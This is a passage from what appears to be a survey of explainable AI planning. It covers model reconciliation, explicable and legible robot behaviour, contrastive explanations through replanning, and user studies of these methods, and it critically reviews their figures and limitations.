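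The scoring supports the point about caution. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. A participant who asked on every map and always judged correctly scored 12 × 45 = 540, exactly enough for the full bonus. But the small penalty for asking makes it harder to explain why people so often didn't ask about a route that looked bad. Model reconciliation assumes that users notice when a plan is suboptimal in their own model, and many of these participants apparently did not.

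The counts behind these percentages are also puzzling. The preprint mentions 382 cases that required an explanation, plus 65 others, but 27 people with twelve maps each could have seen only 324 routes.

Both samples were small, the participants were young, and the robot and the user disagreed only about the map. A missing precondition, such as Fetch's need to tuck its arm before moving, is harder to draw than a blocked corridor, and people may have more trouble applying an edit that adds one.

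### Doing what the commander expects

Participants asked for far fewer explanations when the route was optimal on their own map. A robot can therefore choose an explicable plan, one that is optimal or nearly optimal in the user's model. Formally, the plan π must be valid in R, and C(π, U) must be close to C\*(U). The robot still needs its own model because the route the commander expects may be blocked.

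Besides using plan cost, Sreedharan and colleagues' book measures how far a plan is from what the user expects by comparing the sets of actions in the two plans. The distance is 1 minus the fraction of actions in either plan that appear in both. Fetch's four-step plan shares three actions with the expected plan, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A planner that minimizes such a distance can't stop at the first plan that looks good, because a late step may make it less like what the user expects. The book's example is a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator.

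Explicable plans can be expensive. The second study also included balanced plans, for which the robot gives up some efficiency in return for a shorter explanation. The averages were:

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Edits explained |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | none |

On average, the first edit saves 7.5 units of cost, and the next 1.5 edits together save only 3. These averages come from different sets of cases (124, 25 and 40), so they only roughly indicate what the robot would gain on any one map.

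Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, introduced a search called MEGA that makes this trade-off while the robot is planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, describe it as choosing a plan π and a set of edits E that minimize

|E| + α × (C(π, R) − C\*(R)),

where |E| is the number of edits and α is the weight on the robot's extra cost. The plan must be valid in R and optimal in the user's edited model. With the averages above, the optimal plan scores 2.5, the balanced plan 1 + 3α and the explicable plan 10.5α. The robot should therefore choose the explicable plan if α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan if it is between 0.13 and 0.5, and its own optimal plan if it is higher.

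In their demonstration, the robot has to photograph a room, and the route the commander expects is blocked. If α is small, the robot clears rubble from another corridor and explains only that the expected route is blocked. If α is large, the robot takes a shorter route through collapsed walls and adds two more edits to explain that this route is open. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs one edit.

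A robot that behaves as the user expects also leaves the user's mistakes uncorrected. In one example from the book, the formula penalizes each edit so heavily that the robot clears a passage full of rubble and explains nothing. The commander still believes that a corridor elsewhere is clear when fire has blocked it, which is bad if she later sends a person that way. The formula accounts for how many edits the robot has to communicate, but not for what the commander might do with the information.

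It also ignores the effort of checking a plan. Chakraborti and colleagues concluded from the unnecessary requests that future versions should account for this effort. They also found that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask for explanations than the other, and suggested that the robot learn a separate α for each person.

### When the robot does not know what the user believes

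In both studies the robot had an exact copy of the user's model, because the experimenters had supplied the outdated map. The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that the robot usually has to estimate the user's model, and a minimal explanation depends heavily on that estimate because it leaves out whatever the user is assumed to know. If the porter has never heard that crossing the courtyard requires an open gate, telling him that the gate is shut does not explain the robot's plan.

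Chakraborti and colleagues reply that a rescue team does start with a shared floor plan. The book makes a similar point about factories and households, where people often have clear expectations about how to do a task. This argument holds in some settings, but not for a stranger who meets the delivery robot in a corridor.

The robot can instead plan its explanation for several possible versions of the user's model at once. It keeps a list of statements that the user may or may not believe, each with a probability. A list of k uncertain statements gives 2ᵏ possible models. An explanation's robustness is the total probability of the models in which the explanation makes the robot's plan optimal.

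Suppose the porter thinks the gate is open, and the robot estimates a 70% chance that he knows crossing requires an open gate. The explanation "the gate is shut" then has a robustness of 0.7. Adding "crossing requires an open gate" raises the robustness to 1 and makes the explanation conformant, meaning that it works whichever model the porter has. But there is a 70% chance that the addition tells him something he already knows. In a rescue example with four uncertain statements, and so sixteen possible models, the conformant explanation has three edits, one of which the commander already knows. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that redundant edits may annoy people and reduce their trust.

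The robot builds and tests two models instead of all sixteen. The easiest has every helpful statement and no uncertain obstacle, and the hardest has every obstacle and no uncertain help. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them. If it is also optimal in the easiest model, it is optimal in all of them, because any better plan that worked in another model would also work in the easiest one.

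To avoid redundant edits, the robot can ask before it explains. In another example, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. She does, and the robot's plan is now optimal in every model she might still have, so it explains nothing more. Sreedharan and colleagues see the same risk of lying by omission here, because the robot exploits what she doesn't know.

The same method can produce one explanation for several listeners with different beliefs. But someone has to list what is uncertain and estimate the probabilities. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that a list long enough to cover every possible user probably won't lead to short explanations.

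**Learning from people's reactions.** *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to reconcile models without having the user's model. Its example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute and sometimes detours to a docking station to recharge or to have a fragile box checked. A new employee finds the detours baffling.

The employee could point to the puzzling step, but that may not be enough. If the robot explains that the station recharges its battery, an employee who thinks the battery is full will still be confused. Sreedharan and colleagues write short messages about the robot's model, such as that the robot slips with probability 0.25 on grey cells. They show test users some of these messages, followed by single steps of the robot's behaviour, and ask whether each step makes sense. A program learns from the answers to predict which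 steps will make sense after which messages. For a new user, it picks the set of messages that takes the least effort to convey and after which every step should make sense.

This requires test users who think like the eventual user. It is also in tension with the book's warning against explanations that merely please people, because the labels record only whether a step seems reasonable. Every message comes from the robot's own model, so the program can't make up a false one, though it can still choose a true message that satisfies people for the wrong reason.

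**Coarser models.** A newcomer may know fewer facts than the robot. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) assumes that the user's model is the robot's model with some facts removed, but does not assume which ones. One example is a planetary rover that can take a rock sample only if its battery is above 75%. A user whose model leaves out battery levels will expect it to take samples at any time.

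The possible models form a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact. When the user proposes a foil, the robot rules out every model in which it would fail, since the user evidently thinks it would work. The robot then looks for the fewest facts it could teach the user that would make the foil fail in the user's model. If the porter proposes crossing the courtyard, the robot needs to introduce only the fact "gate open". The porter then learns that crossing requires an open gate and that the gate is shut.

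Removing facts in this way only removes obstacles, so any plan that works in the robot's model also works in the user's. The robot therefore has to refute the foil but never has to defend its own plan. This is no longer true if the user holds false beliefs rather than just lacking facts, because the user may then think the robot's plan is impossible too, even though the robot can still refute the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting the user ask about individual steps in that case. The method, as they describe it, also doesn't handle a foil that works but costs more than the robot's plan.

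Coarser models may also help people who know all the facts but can't keep track of them. The robot can show them a simplified problem in which the foil already fails, so they have less to think through.

### The order of the edits

The learning method assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) argues that it does, because people revise their expectations after each piece of information. In the paper's example, Monica tells a friend who wants to go shopping that the car is ready and that the rain will stop soon. She mentions only afterwards that the shops are closed for a holiday. All three statements are true, but she should have told her friend about the closed shops first.

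Participants were asked to explain changes in a building to someone trapped inside, one change at a time. A program learned from the orders they chose how to score each possible next change. The score depended on how much the change would alter the listener's best plan and on features of the building. In the first test, set in an office after an earthquake, the program's order matched the participants' in 23 of 27 cases.

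In the second, set in a damaged nuclear plant, new participants had to find a safe way out after learning which places were dangerous:

| Order of the information | Correct plans | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The workload score comes from a standard NASA questionnaire, and lower is better. Zakershahrak and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in workload. The evidence on correct plans is weaker, because one error in 27 against seven in 48 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.25), and only twelve people received the information by distance. The researchers also excluded 76 of the 163 people recruited for failing a comprehension check or taking more than four minutes. People who found an explanation hard to follow were probably more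 likely to run out of time, so the results may understate how much trouble each order caused.

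## Why this action rather than that one: answers computed by replanning

Model reconciliation requires an estimate of what the user believes, and the robot often doesn't have one. If the user names a foil, meaning the alternative they have in mind, the robot can explain its choice without that estimate. It adds the foil to its own planning model as a requirement, plans again and compares the new plan with the original to show the user what their suggestion would have led to.

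Suppose a robot starts at a depot and has to visit two places, A and B. Driving takes 4 minutes between the depot and A, 3 minutes between the depot and B, and 2 minutes between A and B. The quickest plan is to visit B first, which takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. If somebody asks "why not A first?", the robot plans again with the requirement that A come first. The best plan now takes 4 + 2 = 6 minutes, so the robot answers that visiting A first would take a minute longer.

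Now suppose B closes at minute 5. The original plan still works, because the robot reaches B at minute 3. But if it goes to A first, it can't reach B before minute 6. No plan that goes to A first works, so the answer to the same question changes from "that would take longer" to "that is impossible".

### Turning a question into a constraint

Fox and colleagues proposed a simple version of this method in 2017. The program follows the original plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserts the user's action and plans again from the resulting state. The planner may then immediately undo the user's action and return to the original plan. Forbidding it to revisit the state before the user's action doesn't fully solve this problem, because it can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. If it does, the program can still compare the costs of the two routes up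 to where they meet. The planner may also produce a plan for a different goal, or find no plan at all.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues define the method more generally in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). A constraint φ is any property that a plan either has or lacks. Adding φ to a planning model M gives a hypothetical model, M × φ, and every plan for this model is a plan for M that has property φ. The user looks at the resulting hypothetical plan and can then ask another question, which adds another constraint, or go back and try a different question.

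To avoid having to modify the planner, Krarup and colleagues write each constraint into the planning model itself. Two of their translations need only one new fact each:

| | To force action a | To forbid action a |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | "a done" | "a not done" |
| Starting state | false | true |
| Effect of a | makes the fact true | makes the fact false |
| Goal | also requires the fact | also requires the fact |

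If the user wants to forbid an action, Krarup and colleagues add a fact that starts out true and that the goal requires to be true. The forbidden action makes the fact false and no action can restore it, so any plan that includes the forbidden action misses the goal. For questions about timing, they add a fact that is true only during the time window and make it a precondition of the action.

To answer "why not A first?", the planner replans with driving from the depot to B forbidden. The only other way out of the depot leads to A, so the planner finds the six-minute plan, or no plan if B closes at minute 5.

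Forcing the drive from the depot to A doesn't guarantee that the robot visits A first. As long as B stays open, this constraint also gives 6 minutes. Once B closes at minute 5, however, the planner can send the robot to B (minute 3), back to the depot (minute 6) and on to A (minute 10). This plan contains the forced drive, so the user would be told that their suggestion takes 10 minutes, although visiting A first is impossible. The planner has correctly solved a problem that doesn't match the user's question. A user who sees only the total time can't notice this, which is a good reason to show the whole hypothetical plan.

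### Questions people ask about plans

To find out which constraints they needed, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 asked why, 6 asked what and 5 asked how. The researchers sorted them as follows:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 |
| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 |
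| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why is A before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 |
| Why is A outside a certain time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 |
| Why is A at this time, rather than earlier or later by some amount? | 6 |
| Why is A not in a certain time window? | 2 |
| Anything else | 17 |

The study provides translations for every question type except the last, and the translated types cover 151 questions, or 90%. It also concludes that 90% of the questions were contrastive, but this partly reflects how the questions were sorted. Almost half are in the first row, where the foil is the absence of the action. Any question of the form "why did it do A?" fits there, even if the person had an unstated alternative in mind. The study is better evidence that people ask about individual actions rather than about how the planner works.

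Other questions concern the plan as a whole. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) handles eight types of question, including why the plan takes so long and why it has so many steps. Hybrid systems combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as the speed of a car.

Fox and colleagues add questions that arise while the robot is carrying out a plan, such as why it needs to replan now. In their example, an underwater robot inspecting a site observes at time 215 that two points on its map aren't connected after all, and its plan requires it to travel between them at time 401. The program had listed the facts that the plan's actions depend on, so it can answer without a foil, by naming the fact that changed and the later action that would fail.

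### Two robots in a warehouse

Krarup and colleagues illustrate their method with two robots, Tom and Jerry, which move two pallets around a ring of six shelves. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. In the optimal plan, which takes 20.003 units of time, Tom sets up the two shelves and moves out of the way, and Jerry delivers both pallets.

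| Question | Hypothetical plan |
|---|---|
| Why does Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | 23.502 |
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | 23.502 |
| Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2? | 27.503 |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 at this point, rather than load pallet 2? | no plan |

Tom has already set up both shelves, but he drives to shelf 2 so that Jerry can deliver a pallet to shelf 1. In the hypothetical plan, Tom stays at shelf 1, so Jerry can't deliver there and Tom has to go back for pallet 2 himself.

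The second and fourth questions both propose that Tom load pallet 2, but the answers are different. If the planner can choose when Tom loads it, he sets up the shelves first and the plan takes 3.5 units longer. If he has to load it instead of setting up shelf 6, both robots are soon carrying pallets and no shelf is ready, so neither can ever unload. A user who hears only "impossible" might wrongly conclude that Tom can never carry pallet 2.

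Forcing an action can also produce a plan in which the action does nothing useful. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner returns a plan that takes 23.004 units, in which Tom sets up shelf 4 and neither robot uses it. The user still doesn't know whether setting it up could have helped. Krarup and colleagues therefore add a stricter translation that tracks which facts depend on the suggested action and requires at least one goal to depend on it. In the new plan, which takes 29.003 units, Tom unloads a pallet at shelf 4, picks it up again and continues. The goal now formally depends on shelf 4, but the plan would work just as well without the set-up, the unloading and the reloading.

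### How far to trust the comparison

Krarup and colleagues check every hypothetical plan against the original planning model, so a user can rely on it to work and to have the stated cost. But it may not be the best plan that satisfies the constraint, because many planners return the first good plan they find. A poor hypothetical plan makes the user's suggestion look worse than it is, so Sarwar built a tool that replans repeatedly to look for a better plan.

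If the hypothetical plan has a lower cost than the original, this proves that the original wasn't optimal and the user has found an improvement. Krarup and colleagues count this as a success because they see the exchange as a negotiation that may end with either plan. The user may also reject every plan offered, and the program can't detect which of these outcomes has occurred.

The comparison also depends on what the user cares about. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, argue that a planner can justify its actions by showing that they are better than those the user would have chosen, or at least no worse. But one plan may be slower but cheaper than another, so the program has to work out whether the user cares more about time or money. For example, showing that a toll road saves a minute doesn't justify the route to a user who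 would rather avoid the toll.

### When no plan satisfies the constraint

Krarup and colleagues leave open how to explain that a constraint is impossible to satisfy. In that case their program fails to produce a plan, and the user has to try something else.

Failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Sarwar points out that planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. When a planner fails, he therefore separately checks what the system could reach within a set bound, to establish whether a plan is absent. Without such a check, one can honestly say only that the planner found no plan.

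Even a proof gives the user little information. Eifler and colleagues offer a more informative answer, which Chakraborti and colleagues summarize in their survey. The user lists properties that a plan might have and asks about one of them, and the explanation is a list of the other properties that follow from it. To compute this, Eifler and colleagues treat the properties as goals in oversubscription planning, which handles problems with more goals than one plan can achieve.

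Suppose the robot that has to visit A and B must reach B before it closes at minute 5, and the user has four wishes: visit A, visit B, go to A first, and finish by minute 4. We want to find the minimal conflicts, which are sets of wishes that no plan can fulfil together, but where giving up any one wish allows some plan to fulfil the rest.

A program can find them by testing small sets before larger ones. Each wish is possible on its own. Of the six pairs, only "visit B" and "go to A first" fails, because the robot would reach B at minute 6. Any larger set that contains this pair must fail too, so the program can skip the three sets that do. Two sets of three wishes remain. The robot can visit A, go there first and finish by minute 4, but it can't visit both places by then, since the quickest route takes 5 minutes. The program has solved 12 planning problems to settle all 15 sets, and has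 found two minimal conflicts:

- go to A first, visit B
- visit A, visit B, finish by minute 4

The robot can now answer "why not A first?" by saying that it would then be unable to visit B. The user may decide that B can wait until tomorrow. With n wishes, the method has to check 2ⁿ − 1 sets of wishes, so it suits a short list.

The conflict doesn't include the closing time that causes it. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a kind of explanation called an excuse, a change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. Here the robot could say that it would go to A first if B stayed open until minute 6. A shorter road from the depot to A would also work, but the user can't do much about that. Assigning larger penalties to less practical changes lets the program select the practical ones.

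Sarwar instead uses irreducible infeasible sets, which are sets of constraints that can't all hold, but could if we removed any one of them. In the example, four constraints explain why the plan fails: the robot can't leave before minute 0, it needs at least 4 minutes to reach A, it needs at least 2 more to reach B, and it has to arrive at B by minute 5.

### Which fact makes the difference

The same problem arises when a plan exists but is worse than the original, because the user may not be able to tell from the difference which fact is responsible. In the warehouse, the questions about Tom's drive and about pallet 2 lead to the same hypothetical plan, which is 3.5 units longer than the original. To make sense of the drive, the user needs to know that a shelf has room for only one robot, and they can't learn that from the number.

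Fox and colleagues give an example with two planetary rovers. The planner assigns a rock sample to Rover 0, and the user asks why Rover 1 didn't take it. When the planner replans without Rover 0's sampling action, Rover 1 does everything and the mission takes 63.006 units of time instead of 53.003. Fox and colleagues admit that "it leads to a worse plan" is not a very satisfactory answer.

They then ask why Rover 0 does nothing in the new plan. When they require it to do something, the planner adds a pointless drive. When they require it to achieve a goal without taking that sample, the planner finds no plan, because Rover 0 can't reach the soil the mission has to sample and only Rover 1 has the right camera for the photograph. The rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do. These two facts answer the original question much better than the ten extra units of time, but finding them took further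 questions and a look at the problem description.

In simple cases, a program could find the responsible fact by changing one fact at a time and replanning. In the example with A and B, visiting A first takes a minute longer. Both plans include the drive between A and B, so changing its length to 1 or 20 minutes doesn't change that gap. But if the drive from the depot to A took 2 minutes instead of 4, going to A first would be quicker. The robot can therefore say that it went to B first because B is closer to the depot. With hundreds of facts, this method takes a lot of replanning, and sometimes no single change will reverse the result.

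The nurse-scheduling program by Merhout and Inclezan avoids the problem because each penalty is for breaking a particular rule. When a user asks why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the program answers that her first day off should be a Saturday, because the schedule without that day off gets a 3-point penalty for breaking that rule. This works because the programmers wrote a plain English sentence for each rule.

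Another of their examples shows how such an answer can be overstated. The user asks why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. The solver can't find the best alternative in a reasonable time, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule the solver has found, in which a nurse called Yanni has to work at night instead of during the day. The explanation states that all possible schedules would violate the rules, although the solver hasn't established this. Its only caveat is that other schedules may violate different rules.

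Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine understood each explanation at first reading, but three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's.

### Contrastive explanations without replanning

Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions usually choose among ready-made plans arranged in a tree, so they can answer contrastive questions without planning again. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff starts from a full explanation of an action and removes whatever doesn't help explain why the agent rejected the foil.

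His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen with a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or to a shop if it has money. It takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full explanation of why it took its own card has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- a staff card was available
- it had its own card
- Ann was out
- it preferred the kitchen to the shop
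- it preferred its own card to a colleague's

If the user asks why the agent didn't take a colleague's card, the only two of these that matter are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The other four would have been the same whichever card it took.

To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. For full explanations with more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full explanation grew.

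He then tested the explanations with people. Of 161 responses, he discarded 57 from people who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent answers about trust. The remaining 104 participants read about a robot making pancakes and a rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and another none. The table gives their median trust on a five-point scale:

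| | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence.

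The other results are mixed. When participants saw both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. The two groups rated the quality of their explanations about equally. People with contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance given that there were six tests.

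The study measured trust and how well people thought they understood the system, but not whether they could predict what it would do. Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was appropriate. We don't know whether contrastive explanations would also increase trust in a system that was making mistakes.

The preferences may have depended on the choice of foil. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains that it did so because it had a spatula. This assumes that the user wondered why it didn't toss the pancake, and Winikoff suggests that many participants didn't. The problem seems even clearer in a scenario where the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. Most people would want to know why it isn't guiding the rescuer, and the answer is that its battery is low. The contrastive explanation omits the low battery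 and gives the reason the drone is flying to the station rather than charging there, which is that it hasn't arrived yet. Participants preferred the full explanation.

### When the user doesn't name the foil

All of these methods need a foil, which people often leave unsaid. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners work it out. They recruited 200 participants and divided them into four groups, all of which read the same 15 short stories. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, turning on the air conditioning would help, opening the window wouldn't, and Sally opens the window. One group chose which of three foils somebody had in mind when asking why she did so. The other groups answered different questions about the same alternatives, and their answers predicted the first group's choices to different degrees:

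| Question | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before the event) | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

People therefore seem to choose the foil based on what happened. Before the event, a reader might expect Frank to do something about the heat, but after learning that Sally opened the window, they are more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

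Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, with 50 attempts per story. Each model's most frequent answer was compared with the participants', and the two matched in 12 of the 15 stories for Llama 3.1 70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Random guessing would match in about 5. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so later ones may do better.

Besch and Gerstenberg told the participants to assume that the person asking knew everything they knew about the story. A robot often can't assume this. A porter who asks why the delivery robot took the corridor may not know that the gate is shut. If the robot considers only what could have happened given its own knowledge, it will rule out the courtyard, the foil the porter has in mind.

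When the foil is unstated, Winikoff offers a cautious alternative in which the agent considers every action it could have chosen instead and leaves out a fact only if it is irrelevant to all of them. This avoids omitting relevant facts, but the explanation may be no shorter than the full one. In the coffee example, the possible foils include going to the shop, and under Winikoff's rules that foil alone requires all six parts of the full explanation.

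The simplest solution is to have the user state the foil, which both Winikoff and Besch and Gerstenberg recommend. Merhout and Inclezan's program has users fill in a question template, and Krarup and colleagues provide an interface for building questions. But the user has to express the foil using the planning model's actions and objects. Someone who wonders why Tom is "hanging around near shelf 2" has to find the drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2 in the plan before the program can answer.

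## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects: behaviour that shows its goal

In the cases so far, the robot usually explained itself only when asked. A robot can also show people its goal by the way it moves. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table, and two bottles stand close together. The robot's hand starts moving towards the bottle on the right. The person wants to know as early as possible which bottle it is going for, so that they can take the other one.

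If the hand moves in a straight line, it could be going for either bottle during much of the reach, but the person can tell sooner if it first swings out to the right. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, such as the straight reach. Legible motion, such as the swing, lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

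*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the distinction to one in handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, but write more carefully when others have to read the text.

### Inferring the goal from part of a movement

Both properties depend on a cost function C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The lower the cost of a path ξ, the more predictable it is:

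Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to compare the possible ones. Suppose the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability of a goal G is then

P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here ξ_S→Q is the path so far and C[ξ_S→Q] is its cost. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start, S, to G. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

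The formula measures how much of a detour the movement would be if the robot were going to G. Each extra unit of cost multiplies that goal's weight by 1/e, or about 0.37. Dragan and Srinivasa derive this from Bayes' rule by assuming that the observer considers higher-cost paths exponentially less likely. They also use the lowest-cost way of finishing the movement to approximate all the possible ways.

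A path is legible if the true goal G\* becomes probable early:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

In this formula, ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t, and f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

In a simple grid example, a robot starts at (0, 0) and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. A path's length is its number of steps. The robot's goal is either (−1, 4) or (1, 4), each five steps away, and an observer initially considers both goals equally likely.

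If the robot moves up twice, it reaches (0, 2). It has taken two steps and needs three more to reach either goal. The shortest route to each goal is five steps, so each still has a probability of 0.5.

If it moves left and then up, it reaches (−1, 1). The left goal is then three steps away, for a total of five steps again. The right goal is five steps away, for a total of seven, which is a detour of two. The right goal's weight is therefore e⁻² ≈ 0.14, against 1 for the left goal, so the left goal's probability is 1 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 0.88.

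The left step provides all of this information, since the probability is already 0.88 at (−1, 0). If we score whole routes with f(t) = 5 − t, summing over the robot's positions instead of integrating, the route that goes left first scores 0.75 and the one that goes left last scores 0.5. Both routes take five steps, so the robot can be legible here without taking extra steps.

An arm moving through open space usually has only one shortest path, so any swing to the side makes the path longer. To find legible paths, Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts from the most predictable one and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the legibility score. The program has no explicit rule to exaggerate, but its paths bend away from the other object, more so when the objects are close together. If there are three objects in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is also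 the most legible. The program can also move the hand closer to an obstacle than people would expect if that helps to distinguish the goals.

### Tests with viewers

The researchers tested whether predictability and legibility conflict by showing 432 people, recruited online, videos of three characters: a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human whose head was out of the picture. Each character reached for one of two objects along either a predictable or a legible path.

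Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched both videos and rated how well each matched it on a seven-point scale. The others saw a single video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more points the earlier they answered correctly, and none if they were wrong.

Participants who knew the goal rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. Those who had to guess the goal scored 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.019), but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

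The ratings for HERB did not fit the theory, because its legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The paper reports that the ratings of the human character support the theory, but it gives a p-value of 0.28, so either that number is a misprint or the result isn't significant.

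The small effects therefore don't mean that legibility is unimportant. They may reflect how badly a single cost function describes what different people expect.

Later work went beyond videos. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that when people shared a physical task with a robot, predictable and legible motion improved their performance, trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer or more comfortable.

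### When the observer stops believing in either goal

The legibility formula can give high scores to absurd movements. Dragan and Srinivasa's examples use a cost function based on squared speed, under which bending further away from the wrong object always raises the score. This effect is limited on the grid, where a second step to the left lengthens the route to both goals equally, so the left goal stays at 0.88.

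Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost of the path and tested how high the cap should be. They made seven versions of the dot's movement, one predictable and six with caps that doubled from 10 to 320, and collected usable answers from 297 people. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40, then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall, but with high caps most people stopped the video near the beginning, before the strangest part of the movement.

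They then showed 90 other people the first half of a movement and asked them to guess the goal. People were more confident with the cap at 40 than with the straight path or the cap at 320. With the cap at 320, they believed significantly more strongly that the dot was going to neither goal. (For the difference in confidence between the two caps, the paper prints p = 0.45, but its t-value of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.)

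The formula can't represent this suspicion, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) adds a hypothesis that none of the observer's ideas about the robot is right. Under this hypothesis, every possible behaviour has the same small likelihood, as if the robot were moving at random.

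On the grid, we can approximate this by giving "neither goal" a constant weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for a goal that the robot is approaching without a detour. If the robot's first step is to the left, "neither" gets a probability of less than 1%. After four steps to the left, the detours are six steps for the left goal and eight for the right. The old formula gives the left goal 88%. With "neither" included, the left goal gets 19%, the right goal 3% and "neither" 78%. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that a plan the observer can't make sense of isn't legible either.

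The observer may also be less sensitive to cost than the formula assumes. In the 2021 paper, a factor β multiplies the cost, so a low β describes an observer who barely distinguishes efficient routes from inefficient ones. After the robot steps left, an observer with a β of 0.25 assigns the left goal a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.88. If β is 0, the observer learns nothing from the movement.

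A perfectly rational robot can still mislead an observer who has the wrong map. Suppose rubble blocks the cells directly above and to the right of the start, so the shortest route to the right goal begins with a step to the left. An observer who doesn't know about the rubble will give the left goal a probability of 0.88, even though the robot is heading for the right one. To avoid this, the robot would have to correct the observer's map first or choose its route with that map in mind.

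People may tolerate odder movements if they know that the robot is trying to communicate. But Sreedharan and colleagues note that the observer then has to reason about what the robot believes about her, which is considerably harder to model.

### Legible, predictable, explicable and transparent

Researchers have used these words in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey of the field, sort them by what the observer already knows:

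| Term | Does the observer know the goal? | What the behaviour does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | yes | matches a plan the observer would expect |
| Predictable | yes | leaves few ways to continue |
| Legible or transparent | no | leaves few possible goals |

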